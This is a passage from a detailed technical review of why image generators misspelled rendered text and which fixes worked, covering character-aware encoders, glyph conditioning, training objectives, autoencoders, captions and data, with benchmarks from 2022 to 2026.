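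In the paper's headline figures, accuracy rose from 75% to 94% on common words and from 47% to 83% on rare ones. These figures seem to understate the effect of the encoder. The gain on the most common words was more than 25 points over the T5 generators with the same data and training, so the 75% must come from a stronger model. That model was most likely Imagen-AR, a version of Imagen with extra training on uncropped pictures (cropping cuts words off at the edges). Imagen-AR had the T5-XXL encoder and 6.6 times as much training as the new generators, but it was still less accurate. Encoder size doesn't explain the gain either, because the generator with ByT5-XL was also more accurate, and ByT5-XL is 43% smaller than T5-XXL.

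The reading program made mistakes, so the researchers checked 128 of its verdicts by eye. It had never marked a wrong word as correct, but 34% of the ByT5-XXL images it had marked wrong were actually right, compared with 9% for T5-XXL. The researchers thought the true benefit might therefore be larger than measured. Correcting for these mistakes barely changes the gap in percentage points, since it adds about 6 points to ByT5-XXL's measured accuracy of 83% and about 5 to T5-XXL's 47%. The ratio between their error rates grows from about 3 to more than 4. The 34% and 9% figures are each based on only 32 images.

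Character-blind generators drew common words much better than rare ones, even though T5-XXL's encoder spelled both about equally well in plain text on WikiSpell. Common words appear on far more signs, packages and book covers, so the image network probably learned many of them directly from pictures. Ramesh and colleagues had suggested the same about DALL-E 2's tokenizer. This explanation implies that more image data can replace letter input for common words long before it does for rare ones.

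### The price of letters, and a cheap way around it

ByT5 made the generators worse at some other things. Liu and colleagues had raters compare the generators on DrawBench, the prompt set written for Imagen. The raters found the images about equally realistic, but preferred the T5-XXL generator on 60% of the prompts for how well its images matched the request. The ByT5 generators were better on prompts about text and counting, but did particularly badly on colour, and might draw a yellow banana when asked for a red one.

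It isn't clear that letter-level input caused this. ByT5 was trained on roughly 70 times less English text than T5, because most of its training was in other languages and each byte carries less text than a token. The researchers also kept the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, at 30 for every generator. A higher value might have suited ByT5 better.

The combined generator received the outputs of both T5-XXL and ByT5-Small, which has 220 million encoder parameters and makes the whole text encoder only 4.8% larger. Its disadvantage in following prompts shrank to within the margin of error, and it kept the large gain in spelling. Raters also preferred it to the T5-XXL generator on 175 more creative prompts, such as words made of coffee beans or smoke. This made the approach more attractive to developers than the scale equivalent alone would suggest,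 because they could add a small component for spelling and keep the large encoder for everything else.

### Separating the causes by their errors

With the same image network behind each encoder, the researchers could look for mistakes that went away when letters came in.

| Error | Example | With T5 | With letter input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong word part | demonstrated → demonstrafied | yes | not seen |
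| Sound-alike spelling | accommodate → accomidate | yes | not seen |
| Added letter | debut → debust | yes | not seen |
| Dropped letter | experiments → experimets | yes | yes |
| Repeated letter | possible → posssible | yes | yes |
| Merged or misshapen letters | two letters run together | yes | yes |

Irregular verbs gave the clearest evidence. For 23 common past tenses such as "began", "chose" and "dug", the T5 generators wrongly added -ed in 11% of images, and the generators with letter input never did. Without the letters of "fought", an image network receives mostly the meaning, "fight, in the past", and can easily add the regular ending and draw "fighted".

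The errors were also distributed differently. On the most common words, the ByT5 generators never got all four images of a word wrong, while the T5 generators got all four wrong for at least 10% of words. If a generator misspelled the word in a third of its images, roughly the T5 rate for common words, and the errors fell at random, all four images would be wrong for only 1.2% of words. The T5 failures were therefore concentrated on particular words, as you would expect if the network had no usable spelling for them. The T5-XXL generator never spelled "exquisite" correctly in more than 100 attempts. Drawing more samples won't help much with such a word, but it helps a great deal with the ByT5 generators' sporadic errors.

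A small test in other languages suggested another cause. The generator with ByT5-XXL understood requests in all 11 languages tested, and ByT5 had spelled 99% of Russian words correctly in the text-only test. But the generator couldn't write "dog" in Cyrillic or any other non-Latin script. About 95% of the captions in the training set were English, so the image network had few examples of those letters to learn from. This failure looks data-bound, so new data seems a more natural remedy than a better encoder or longer training on the same images, but nobody tested that here.

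With the changed encoder, errors in English fell from 25% to 6% on common words and from 53% to 17% on rare ones, or by about three quarters and two thirds. By this rough measure, the encoder caused most of the failure at this scale. That doesn't make the failure architecture-bound by the definitions used here, because Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the old design would have reached the same accuracy with a much larger encoder, a larger image network or more pictures. PaLM's spelling and Parti's progress with size were reasons to think that it might.

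### What the design could not isolate

Because training large language models is expensive, Liu and colleagues had to use existing encoders, which differ in more than their input. ByT5 is multilingual and T5 is not, so the image experiment mixed the effect of seeing letters with the effect of training on many languages. Liu and colleagues argued that multilingual training usually makes a model worse at English, so the benefit of letters is, if anything, larger than it appears. This argument is convincing for spelling, but it doesn't explain why ByT5 generators ignored colours.

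*PosterMaker* (2025) argues that a later ByT5-based system renders text accurately because of character-level visual features distilled from an image-recognition network, and that such features are enough without ByT5. This doesn't undermine the 2022 result, because the ByT5 encoders in that experiment were frozen and had no visual training. Together, the two findings suggest that accurate text depends on having a separate representation for each character, whatever its source.

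The experiment was also limited by keeping the encoders frozen, since training a character-blind encoder together with the generator might teach it to spell. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They trained smaller T5 encoders to replace T5-XXL in the generator FLUX, using many prompts that ask for text. FLUX wrote 42% of words correctly with T5-Base, against 59% with the original T5-XXL. The 42% is respectable given that a decoder using T5-Base's frozen output had spelled only 14% of the most common words, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Wang and colleagues also drew the training and test words from the same list of frequent words and short sentences, so the encoder may have learned many of them individually. Accuracy still depended on encoder size, falling to 12% with the smallest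 T5, a far steeper loss than in general image quality.

Finally, each picture was only 64 pixels across and contained a single word. A long word had only a few pixels for each letter, which may have caused some of the merged and misshapen letters. The generators also had no autoencoder, so the experiment couldn't show how an autoencoder damages small text.

### The forecast for the remaining errors

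Even the best generators sometimes dropped, repeated or merged letters, and all of them struggled with sentence-length prompts. For a sign reading "Please refrain from arguing with the chimpanzees", the ByT5-XXL generator usually spelled the hard words correctly but dropped or repeated letters and whole words. Liu and colleagues concluded that a better text encoder would not solve this, and predicted that fixing the remaining errors would require "changes to the image generation module".

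The experiment gave good evidence that most of the remaining errors arose outside the text encoder, since ByT5's frozen encoder passed on the right letters for about 98% of words. It gave much weaker evidence that the image network needed a different design rather than just a larger size, because every generator tested had an image network of the same design and size. For long sentences, Liu and colleagues named larger models and longer training as possible remedies, alongside design improvements. They suspected that diffusion has particular trouble arranging words because it draws all parts of a picture at once, but they did not test this against a generator that draws in sequence.

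A careful reader in early 2023 could therefore have been fairly confident that letter input would remove most misspellings of single English words with modest drawbacks, and that character-blind encoders would do the same if they became large enough. For dropped letters and muddled sentences, the paper identified the component to watch but didn't settle whether it needed a new design or just more training. That question was still in dispute when models could render short signs almost flawlessly.

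## 2023 to 2024: repairs to the encoder, the layout, the autoencoder and the captions

Within months, tests of DeepFloyd IF partly answered the question of whether a larger image network would help. This freely available generator follows Imagen's design and came in three sizes, all with the same T5-XXL encoder and training images. *GlyphControl* (Yang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) tested all three on simple prompts that ask for a given word, with words from four frequency groups. Ignoring capitalization, the smallest version got 18% right, the middle one 26% and the largest 33%, while the system grew from 2.1 to 6.0 billion parameters, not counting the text encoder. A larger image network therefore helped even with a character-blind encoder, but the largest version still got two words in three wrong.

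Most researchers tried to repair a component instead. Each repair was based on a guess about which part caused the failure. Ablations, which remove or swap one part of a system at a time, can show how good that guess was.

### Giving the image network a picture of the text

Yang and colleagues guessed that the image network lacked information about the shapes and positions of letters. Their system, GlyphControl, draws the requested text in a plain font on a blank canvas, at the intended size and position. A trainable copy of the diffusion network processes this canvas and passes its output to the original network, which stays frozen. To make the training canvases, a text-recognition program finds the writing in real images and a second program redraws it. Because the canvas supplies the spelling and position of the text, the network only has to turn the plain letters into, for example, painted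 wood or neon.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 wrote 3% of the words correctly by itself and 48% with GlyphControl, which has 1.3 billion parameters, again without the text encoder. A power law through the smallest and largest DeepFloyd models would reach 48% at about 22 billion parameters, and one through the two largest at about 51 billion. By this rough measure the repair was worth a 4- to 8-fold increase in the size of DeepFloyd's image networks. But the glyph canvas doesn't deserve all the credit, because Yang and colleagues also trained on up to 10 million images selected for prominent text, with new machine-written captions. (With only 100,000 such images the score was already 37%.)

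With GlyphControl, the user chooses where the text goes. *TextDiffuser* (2023) added a transformer that plans the layout from the prompt. As *Refining Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) explains, the planner outputs a box for each keyword, a program draws the letters inside the boxes, and the diffusion network receives a map of which character belongs where. Training also includes a penalty for letters that a separate network can't find in the right places. *Glyph-ByT5* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that on TextDiffuser's own benchmark, TextDiffuser got every word right in 56% of its images, compared with 3% for DeepFloyd. A successor that plans layouts with a language model reached 58%.

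These methods worked much less well on long texts, even when the network had a picture of the right letters. When Liu, Liang and colleagues attached GlyphControl to SD-XL, a later Stable Diffusion model, 65% of the words it drew were right in texts of up to 20 characters, but only 33% in texts of more than 100.

### Changing what training rewards

The standard diffusion loss averages the error over the whole picture. If a sign with ten letters covers 5% of the image, it contributes roughly 5% of the loss, and one wrong letter contributes about half a percent. The network can reach a low loss without learning to spell, so the failure might be partly due to the training objective.

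AnyText, a system from late 2023, addressed this by using a text-recognition model to check the writing during training. *CharGen* (2024) reports that the check covers only the region containing text, so a wrong letter counts for more than its small share of the image's pixels.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on such penalties in *Empowering Backbone Models for Visual Text Generation with Input Granularity Control*. They fine-tuned SD-XL with a similar reading penalty and two others. One multiplies the error in the text region by the ratio of the image's area to the text's, so the error on a sign that covers 5% of the picture is multiplied by 20. The other pushes the model's attention for a word toward the region where the word should appear. When SD-XL wrote a word correctly, the word's vector had influenced the region with the writing, but when it failed, the vector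 had influenced irrelevant areas.

Li and colleagues also suspected the tokenizer. From 5,000 common words, they picked 100 that byte pair encoding splits and 100 that it leaves whole, all five to eight letters long. SD-XL wrote 30% of the split words correctly and 46% of the whole ones. They concluded that a network has trouble assembling a word from pieces. Another possible explanation is that the split words are rarer, since the tokenizer tends to split rare words. Choosing from a list of common words only partly removes that difference.

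T5-Base showed the opposite pattern on WikiSpell, where words kept as single tokens were the hardest to spell because the decoder had no training in spelling them. An image network gets that training from pictures of common words.

To fix this, Li and colleagues rendered each requested word as a small image, passed the image through a text-recognition network and gave the generator the resulting vector instead of the word's tokens. The table shows the ablations for English. The F1 score combines the share of drawn words that are correct with the share of requested words that appear, and a perfect score is 1.

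| Version of SD-XL | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.125 |
| All changes | 0.312 |
| All changes, but subword tokens as input | 0.202 |
| All changes, but letters and subword tokens as input | 0.210 |
| Without the attention penalty | 0.250 |
| Without the extra weight on text regions | 0.244 |
| Without the reading penalty | 0.241 |
| All changes, half the images and training steps | 0.205 |
| All changes, a fifth of the images and training steps | 0.146 |

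Each penalty helped, which supports the idea that the usual objective gives too little weight to text. The new input helped more, but its scale equivalent was only about 2, because the system with the new input and half the training scored about the same as the one with subword tokens and full training. The run took less than eight hours on eight processors, and nobody knows whether the factor would stay that low in longer runs.

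Spelling words out letter by letter added almost nothing here, although it had helped a lot in 2022. The most likely reason is that SD-XL's CLIP encoders were originally trained on subword tokens and had only 10,000 steps of training on spelled-out words, while ByT5 was trained on bytes throughout its original training.

### A text encoder that knows what letters look like

Liu, Liang and colleagues started from ByT5 but thought that knowing the letters of a word wasn't enough. They wanted the encoder's vectors to reflect how the letters look on a page. They generated up to a million images of text in various fonts and colours, and had a frozen vision network, DINOv2, turn each text box into a vector x. Then they trained ByT5-Small so that its vector y for the same text would lie close to x and far from the vectors for other texts. For box i the loss is

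loss = −log [ exp(t xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t xᵢ·yⱼ) ]

where j runs over the texts in the batch and t is a learned constant. A second term does the same with images and texts exchanged.

Most texts in a batch differ so much that an encoder could tell them apart without looking at every letter. The researchers therefore added corrupted copies, in which "Happy" might become "Hdppy" or "Happpppy", or lose a letter. These are among the errors that remained after the switch to ByT5 in 2022. In one ablation, adding 16 corrupted copies per text raised precision on the longest texts from 65% to 73%.

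The finished encoder, Glyph-ByT5, supplies SD-XL with vectors only for the text to be drawn. Locations inside a text box attend to Glyph-ByT5's output, and the rest of the image attends to the output of the CLIP encoders. The user or the language model GPT-4 chooses the boxes. The next table gives the percentage of drawn words that were correct, including capitalization, by the number of characters requested.

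| Encoder added to SD-XL | Up to 20 | 20–50 | 50–100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| T5-Large | 48 | 45 | 35 | 26 |
| ByT5-Small | 61 | 53 | 50 | 42 |
| Glyph-ByT5, 500,000 training pairs | 93 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Glyph-ByT5, 1 million training pairs | 94 | 94 | 91 | 89 |

Replacing T5 with a smaller ByT5 raised precision on the longest texts by 16 points, and matching ByT5's vectors to rendered text raised it by another 41 points. This counts against the 2022 forecast that fixing the remaining errors would require changes to the image network, since a better encoder removed most of them. The evidence is not conclusive, because the system also specifies which text to draw in each region of the picture.

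That routing was essential. Simply joining the encoders' outputs into one sequence reduced precision to between 1% and 4%. A similar combination of T5-XXL and ByT5-Small had worked well in 2022, but those generators learned to use both encoders from scratch. Here SD-XL's original weights stayed frozen, with small trainable additions, and the network apparently couldn't learn to use an unfamiliar encoder's output in the training time it had.

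The scaling ablations are more interesting than the headline figures. With 100,000 training pairs, enlarging the encoder from 292 million to 963 million parameters changed precision on the longest texts from 73.3% to 73.7%, and the middle size did slightly worse than both. Liu, Liang and colleagues describe this as a benefit of scale, but their numbers show one only for the shortest texts, where precision rose from 85% to 87%. With the small encoder, ten times as much data reduced the errors on the longest texts from 25% to 10%. Once the encoder received letters and knew their shapes, more examples helped and more parameters barely did. (The researchers enlarged both the set of rendered texts and the set of design images used to train the generator, so the two effects are mixed.)

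DALL-E 3, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored 23% on the shortest texts and 16% on the longest. The comparison favors Glyph-ByT5 because it was built for posters and cards like those in the benchmark and was given boxes to place the text in.

### What the round-trip test can and can't blame on the autoencoder

None of these repairs touched the autoencoder, whose round-trip score sets a ceiling for the whole generator.

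In *TextInVision*, Fallah, Patel and colleagues (2025) encoded and decoded 1,000 images of advertisements, web pages, book covers, posters and billboards, all at least 640 pixels wide. Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder preserved 39% of the words, Stable Diffusion 2.1's preserved 42%, and Flux's preserved 51%. They concluded that the autoencoder is a major bottleneck.

The ceiling for ordinary signs is probably higher than these figures suggest. Even with the Flux autoencoder, images averaged 107 letter errors, so many must have been full of small print. The text-recognition program's reading of the original also served as the correct answer, so if the program misread a word there, a faithful copy could count as wrong unless the program repeated the mistake. In TokBench, which left out such text, the Flux autoencoder preserved nearly all large text at 1,024 pixels.

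Glyph-ByT5 raised SD-XL's precision on long texts from 19% to 89% without changing the autoencoder, so the autoencoder can't have caused more than a small part of the original failure on those designs. Its poor TokBench scores are still strong evidence that it damages small print.

The rest of TextInVision tests whole generators. Fallah and colleagues found only weak correlations between how often a word appears in captions and how many letters the seven models got wrong (from −0.04 to −0.22 for captions from the Laion dataset). Word length mattered more. The models spelled two words totalling 16 letters better than a single 16-letter word, and nonsense strings better than rare real words. This is consistent with the models being able to handle short pieces of almost any spelling but making more mistakes over longer ones, though a single correlation coefficient is a crude way to measure the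 effect of something as skewed as word frequency.

AnyText and GlyphControl often failed to generate long text at all, which inflated their scores because a missing passage can produce fewer counted errors than a garbled one. Three general-purpose generators, Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, produced coherent long text most consistently.

### Better captions

If a photograph of a shop has the caption "a street in the rain", the generator learns nothing about spelling from the word OPEN on the door. Worse, it learns that pictures of streets contain letter-like shapes unrelated to the prompt. To address this, OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, released in 2023, on synthetic captions. The reasoning, as Esser and colleagues summarise it, is that people who write captions concentrate on the main subject and usually leave out the background, the composition and any displayed text.

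"Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis", the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, compared two models of the same design, each trained for 250,000 steps. One was trained on the original captions and the other on an equal mix of original and machine-written ones. The model trained on the mix scored 50% overall on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, compared with 43% for the other model. Its score for placing objects correctly was 18%, up from 6.5%, and its score for matching colours to objects was 25%, up from 12%.

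This is a clean test of captions, but GenEval doesn't test writing. Captions that quote signs would plausibly help a model spell, and GlyphControl's developers and Li and colleagues also wrote new captions for their training images. None of these experiments changed only the captions and then counted correct words. DALL-E 3's low scores on the poster benchmark suggest that recaptioning wasn't enough for long texts in 2023.

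### Stable Diffusion 3: several changes and more scale

Stable Diffusion 3, which Esser and colleagues described in March 2024, combined many of these ideas in one general-purpose model. In earlier designs, the text encoder's vectors stay fixed while the image network uses them. Stable Diffusion 3 puts the text and image vectors into a single sequence. Each kind has its own weights, but attention runs across the whole sequence, so the representation of OPEN can change as the image of the sign forms. On a public dataset, this network had lower validation loss (its error on images kept out of training) and better general image quality than three alternatives, but the comparison did not measure spelling.

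The same is true of the autoencoder. Going from 4 to 16 channels cut the FID of reconstructed images from 2.41 to 1.06. But in generated images, the 16-channel version caught up with the 8-channel one only when the diffusion network had 22 layers, so a developer who tested the change on a small model would have rejected it.

Esser and colleagues then trained the model at several sizes, up to 38 layers and 8 billion parameters. Validation loss fell smoothly with size and training time and showed no sign of levelling off. The GenEval score rose from 0.58 at 18 layers to 0.68 at 38 layers, roughly a ninefold increase in parameters. Human raters also preferred the largest model's text to that of leading competitors, including DALL-E 3. There is no spelling score for each size.

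One ablation did concern text rendering directly. The model has three text encoders, two CLIP networks and T5-XXL. During training, the researchers switched each one off at random in 46% of cases, so a user can leave out T5 without retraining. When raters compared the model with and without T5, the version without it tied on visual appeal, winning 50% of comparisons, but won only 46% on following the prompt and 38% on rendering text. T5 mattered most for longer passages.

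T5 thus improved the writing in images more than anything else the raters judged, though a win rate doesn't measure how many words were wrong. The CLIP encoders must also have supplied a good deal of usable information about spelling, even though the 2022 suspicion of CLIP could be taken to mean that a generator couldn't learn to write from it. All three encoders are character-blind, so Stable Diffusion 3 made its progress without direct letter input.

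Esser and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on human preferences between pairs of images. They report that the tuned model's images generally had better spelling, but they give no error rate. The improvement again suggests that the training objective contributed to the spelling errors.

### Single changes and bundles

The first eight comparisons in the table each change one factor, or nearly so. They give much stronger evidence about causes than the last three, which each change several.

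| Comparison | What changed | Effect on text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd, smallest to largest (Yang and colleagues) | Size of the image network | Correct words: 18% to 33% |
| ByT5 to Glyph-ByT5 (Liu, Liang and colleagues) | Encoder's training on rendered text | Precision on longest texts: 42% to 83% |
| Small to large Glyph-ByT5 (Liu, Liang and colleagues) | Size of the encoder and of the vision network used to train it | Precision on longest texts: 73% to 74% |
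| Subword tokens to whole-word vectors (Li and colleagues) | Text input | F1: 0.202 to 0.312 |
| Reading penalty added (Li and colleagues) | Objective | F1: 0.241 to 0.312 |
| T5 switched off (Esser and colleagues) | Available encoders | 38% win rate against the full model |
| 4 to 16 channels (Esser and colleagues) | Autoencoder | Not measured |
| Mixed captions (Esser and colleagues) | Data | Not measured |
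| GlyphControl against Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Glyph canvas, added network, images, captions | Correct words: 3% to 48% |
| TextDiffuser against DeepFloyd | Layout, character map, objective, data, base model | Fully correct images: 3% to 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 against DALL-E 3 | Almost everything | Raters preferred its text |

None of the successful repairs proves that the failure was architecture-bound, because nobody scaled the old design up to a stated budget. Only the DeepFloyd series came close, with three model sizes, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest. The ablations do show that several different changes could each remove part of the failure at a fixed scale. These included changes to the objective, which had hardly been discussed in the 2022 debate. The largest gap in the ablations is for Stable Diffusion 3, whose developers did not test how a wider autoencoder or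 richer captions affected spelling, though they tested both on other measures before adopting them.

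## 2025 to 2026: legible text, and the dispute over what fixed it

By late 2026 the best generators could draw whole menus, slides and posters, and researchers had mostly stopped testing single words. *TEXTCANVASBENCH* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine generators on 1,600 prompts modelled on real infographics, documents, advertisements and app screens. Half the prompts require at least 240 characters of text, and the longest requires more than 8,000.

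The table gives three of their scores, each out of 100. The score for letter shapes falls when characters are malformed. The score for complete text measures how closely the text a program reads from the image matches all the text requested, with penalties for missing and extra text. For the meaning score, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) checks, for example, whether each price belongs to the right dish.

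| Generator | Developer | Letter shapes | Complete text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 97.7 | 70.8 | 99.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 95.5 | 66.1 | 97.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 94.7 | 64.1 | 91.3 |
| GLM-Image | Z.ai | 93.2 | 51.2 | 60.2 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Alibaba | 91.5 | 53.1 | 80.4 |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | Boogu | 89.4 | 55.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | 84.2 | 39.5 | 61.3 |
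| FLUX.1 [dev] | Black Forest Labs | 71.0 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stability AI | 50.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |

These scores are for prompts with English descriptions, but the text to be drawn stays in its original language, which is sometimes Chinese. This lowers the scores of the two 2024 models at the bottom, which can barely write Chinese.

The 70.8 probably overstates how much text GPT-Image-2 gets wrong, because a picture with more than a quarter of its text wrong or missing could hardly score 99 on meaning. The program that transcribes the pictures may also misread dense pages. However, *UltraText Bench* (2026) warns that a vision-language model can silently correct a misspelling as it reads, so the 99 may be too high.

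The leading models also did better in a smaller audit. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues checked four facts per scene, such as a price and its unit, across 48 pictures from each of five generators. GPT-Image-2 preserved 189 of 192 facts and Nano Banana Pro preserved 191. Some of the other models' errors were in legible text. Seedream changed a price of 12 yuan per skewer to 12 yuan per portion when the menu grew longer, and Boogu labelled brown rice as both 43% and 37%.

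Open models still break down as the text gets denser. On *UltraText Bench*, the December 2025 version of Qwen-Image scored 86.5 out of 100 on the easiest English prompts and 42.9 on the hardest. Even the easy prompts are demanding by the standards of 2022, since one of them describes a bakery front with 423 characters of text in four places. (The score also covers clarity, layout and how well the text fits the scene.)

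Some of this decline may involve no new kind of failure, because small error rates per word compound over a long text.

### Several designs that work

OpenAI's image generator for GPT-4o, released in March 2025 and later sold to developers as GPT Image 1, was an early sign that image models could learn to render long text. It scored 0.956 out of 1 in English on LongText-Bench, a set of 160 prompts for longer texts. OpenAI said that the model was autoregressive, unlike its earlier diffusion models, but did not disclose the model's size, its training data or how it represents pictures.

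Two models are evidence against crediting the switch to autoregression. Parti, an earlier autoregressive model, rendered text inconsistently, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 0.943 with diffusion five months after OpenAI's release. The switch had seemed a plausible explanation because Liu and colleagues suspected in 2022 that diffusion has trouble arranging words.

Commercial products are poor evidence about what made text legible, since they may plan, check and redo a picture before the user sees it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that GPT-Image-2 can take up to 100 times as long as Z-Image-Turbo on a very simple prompt. Some systems avoid drawing the letters. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes one that writes code for web pages, slides and charts, which a browser or similar program renders with ordinary fonts.

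Open models are more informative. Qwen-Image encodes the prompt with a frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which receives subword tokens rather than individual letters. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the developers relied mainly on data to teach Qwen-Image to render text. They collected billions of images with captions that quote any visible text. About 5% of the images are synthetic, made by programs that printed paragraphs on plain backgrounds, placed text on objects such as paper and wooden boards, and filled in templates for slides and app screens. Training progressed from images without text to images with short text, and then to paragraphs.

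The Qwen team also took an autoencoder from a video model, froze the encoder, which compresses images, and retrained only the decoder, which expands them, on pictures full of text. On such pictures, the reconstruction score rose from 26.8 to 36.6 decibels, so the squared error fell to about a tenth of its previous value. The compressed images had therefore already contained much of the fine print, but the old decoder had failed to recover it.

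Their next model compresses images more heavily, and its autoencoder has about 2.4 times the squared error on text. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* still describes much more accurate lettering than in earlier systems, so the autoencoder apparently no longer limited the accuracy of most text.

Other developers kept a component specifically for letters. LongCat-Image splits quoted text into characters, and GLM-Image has a separate encoder for the shapes of the requested text. GLM-Image has the best letter shapes of the six open models in the table, but it trails Boogu and Z-Image-Turbo on complete text. A component that helps draw characters but does little to keep track of a long page would produce roughly this pattern, though one model is weak evidence.

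HiDream-O1-Image has neither an autoencoder nor a separate text encoder. HiDream.ai built the 8-billion-parameter version from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B (*HiDream-O1-Image*, 2026). The network receives the prompt's ordinary tokens and patches of a noisy picture in a single sequence, and predicts the clean patches directly. It scored 0.979 in English and 0.978 in Chinese on LongText-Bench. The company's previous model, HiDream-I1, which had 30.5 billion parameters including its text encoders, scored 0.543 in English and 0.024 in Chinese.

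### Why Chinese lagged behind English

Several models that wrote English well were much worse at Chinese. The table gives their LongText-Bench scores.

| Generator | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.446 | 0.008 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.607 | 0.005 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.956 | 0.619 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.963 | 0.757 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| GLM-Image | 0.952 | 0.979 |
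| HiDream-O1-Image, 8 billion | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| HiDream-O1-Image, over 200 billion | 0.982 | 0.980 |

In FLUX.1, the tokenizer does destroy information. FLUX.1 gets its detailed description of the prompt from T5, whose vocabulary comes from English, German, French and Romanian text. Chinese characters all become the same "unknown" token, so T5 produces identical vectors whether the prompt asks for a sign with the character for tea or the character for fish. With those vectors alone, more training on Chinese signs can't teach the image network to distinguish the two prompts. FLUX.1 also receives a one-vector summary from CLIP, whose tokenizer works on bytes and keeps the characters distinct, but CLIP's training does little to make that vector encode a whole paragraph.

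The tokenizer doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Stable Diffusion 3.5 receives CLIP's vectors for individual tokens as well as T5's, and it still scored 0.008. (CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, and a Chinese character can take two or three, so CLIP would miss the end of a long text.) GPT Image 1 and FLUX.2 evidently receive the characters, since they draw many of them correctly, but they scored 21 to 34 points lower in Chinese than in English.

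A shortage of training examples is a better explanation for those two. Qwen-Image's developers tested single characters and found that the model drew 97% of the 3,500 most common ones correctly, 41% of the next 3,000 and 6% of the 1,605 rarest. The model used the same components for all three groups. Rare characters may also be more intricate, so these figures alone don't prove that the number of examples matters.

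The Boogu team came closer to showing that it does. Their generator could hardly draw characters missing from its training data, but drew characters reliably once they had appeared about 300 times. When the team added more than 300 appearances of characters the generator had failed on, the generator learned to draw them. This is the clearest data-bound failure in this history.

The same failure is also scale-bound if the budget is large enough. A character that appears three times in training needs either 297 more appearances or 100 times as much training on the same mix, so the scale equivalent of the data fix is 100. For a character that never appears, the data fix has no finite scale equivalent.

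Targeted data would require far fewer pictures. Showing each of the 8,105 characters in the Qwen test 300 times takes 2.4 million appearances, which would fit in about 24,000 pictures of 100 characters each. Qwen-Image's synthetic data was far larger than that, but it probably missed the rare characters because its paragraphs came from ordinary writing, where they seldom appear. The developers also discarded any paragraph containing a character they couldn't render, for instance because the font lacked it, which would have removed rare characters most often.

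Accuracy also falls more in Chinese than in English when a page gets crowded. In the audit by Zhaoqianqian and colleagues, when the text around the four facts grew from 256 to 1,024 characters, Boogu's accuracy on those facts fell by 45 points in Chinese scenes and by less than one point in English scenes. The comparison favours English because 1,024 Chinese characters hold much more text than 1,024 letters. It also covers only six scenes in each language.

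### Scale, architecture or data

The best argument for scale is that Qwen-Image and HiDream-O1-Image spell well without direct letter input, even though they still receive the subword tokens that many people blamed in 2022. Their language models had much more training than T5, and results from PaLM had already shown that such models learn to spell as they get larger. Image training has also grown. Parti processed about 3.7 billion examples in training, while the step counts and batch sizes for Qwen-Image-2.0 imply 11 to 22 billion in its first phase alone.

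The 8-billion-parameter HiDream-O1-Image is less than half the size of Parti's largest model but renders text far better. Enlarging it to over 200 billion parameters raised its English score only from 0.979 to 0.982. On CVTG-2K, a benchmark with two to five pieces of English text per picture, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.2%.

This does not show that scale has stopped helping. The Boogu team considers LongText-Bench largely saturated, with the leading models scoring between about 0.96 and 0.99. GLM-Image and GPT-Image-2 are only 0.012 apart on its English prompts, but almost 20 points apart on complete text in the newer benchmark. A 25-fold increase in size might have greatly improved text on dense pages without raising scores on the older benchmark.

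The strongest evidence that architecture matters is FLUX.1's Chinese text, which has a limit that only a different text encoder could remove. HiDream.ai goes further, attributing its model's accuracy directly to dropping the autoencoder and the separate text encoder. But its own account includes other possible reasons: the training data contained many slides, posters and long texts, the final stage rewarded text that a recognition program could read, and a second model rewrites the user's prompt. The December 2025 version of Qwen-Image, which keeps both components, scored 0.956 in English and 0.965 in Chinese.

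Some successful designs have an encoder for letter shapes and others don't, and the same is true of the autoencoder, so neither can be essential. The well-documented designs all use a large, modern language model to process the prompt. This is partly a design change and partly a way to add scale from outside the image generator.

The best-controlled evidence is for data. The Boogu team trained the same model, with the same settings, on 187 million public images and then with a curated collection of 21.6 million added. The English score rose from 0.828 to 0.952 and the Chinese score from 0.869 to 0.969, so about three quarters of the errors disappeared. In a separate test, extra training on the 3,500 most common characters cut the Chinese error rate from 9.5% to 4.6%. The first comparison changes several things about the data at once, including the captions, subjects and amount of text. It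 also starts from a model that already got most of the text right, so it can't explain how models reached that level.

The Qwen team's method for repairing failures also suggests that data and training matter. Their automated system sends each failure of Qwen-Image-2.0 to one of three remedies, which are more reinforcement learning (training on scores for finished pictures), more pre-training data, or better rewriting of prompts. None of these changes the architecture or enlarges the model. But a team that updates a product frequently will prefer repairs that don't require starting again, so the choice of remedies reflects that preference as much as the causes of the failures. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes recent progress to data curation, relabelled images and later-stage training as well as scale, but it is a survey and did not test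 this by experiment.

Training for speed can also affect spelling. *UltraText Bench* compared Z-Image with its Turbo version, trained to draw a picture in fewer steps. Turbo's lettering scored 3.8 points higher for clarity but 14.8 points lower for reproducing the requested text.

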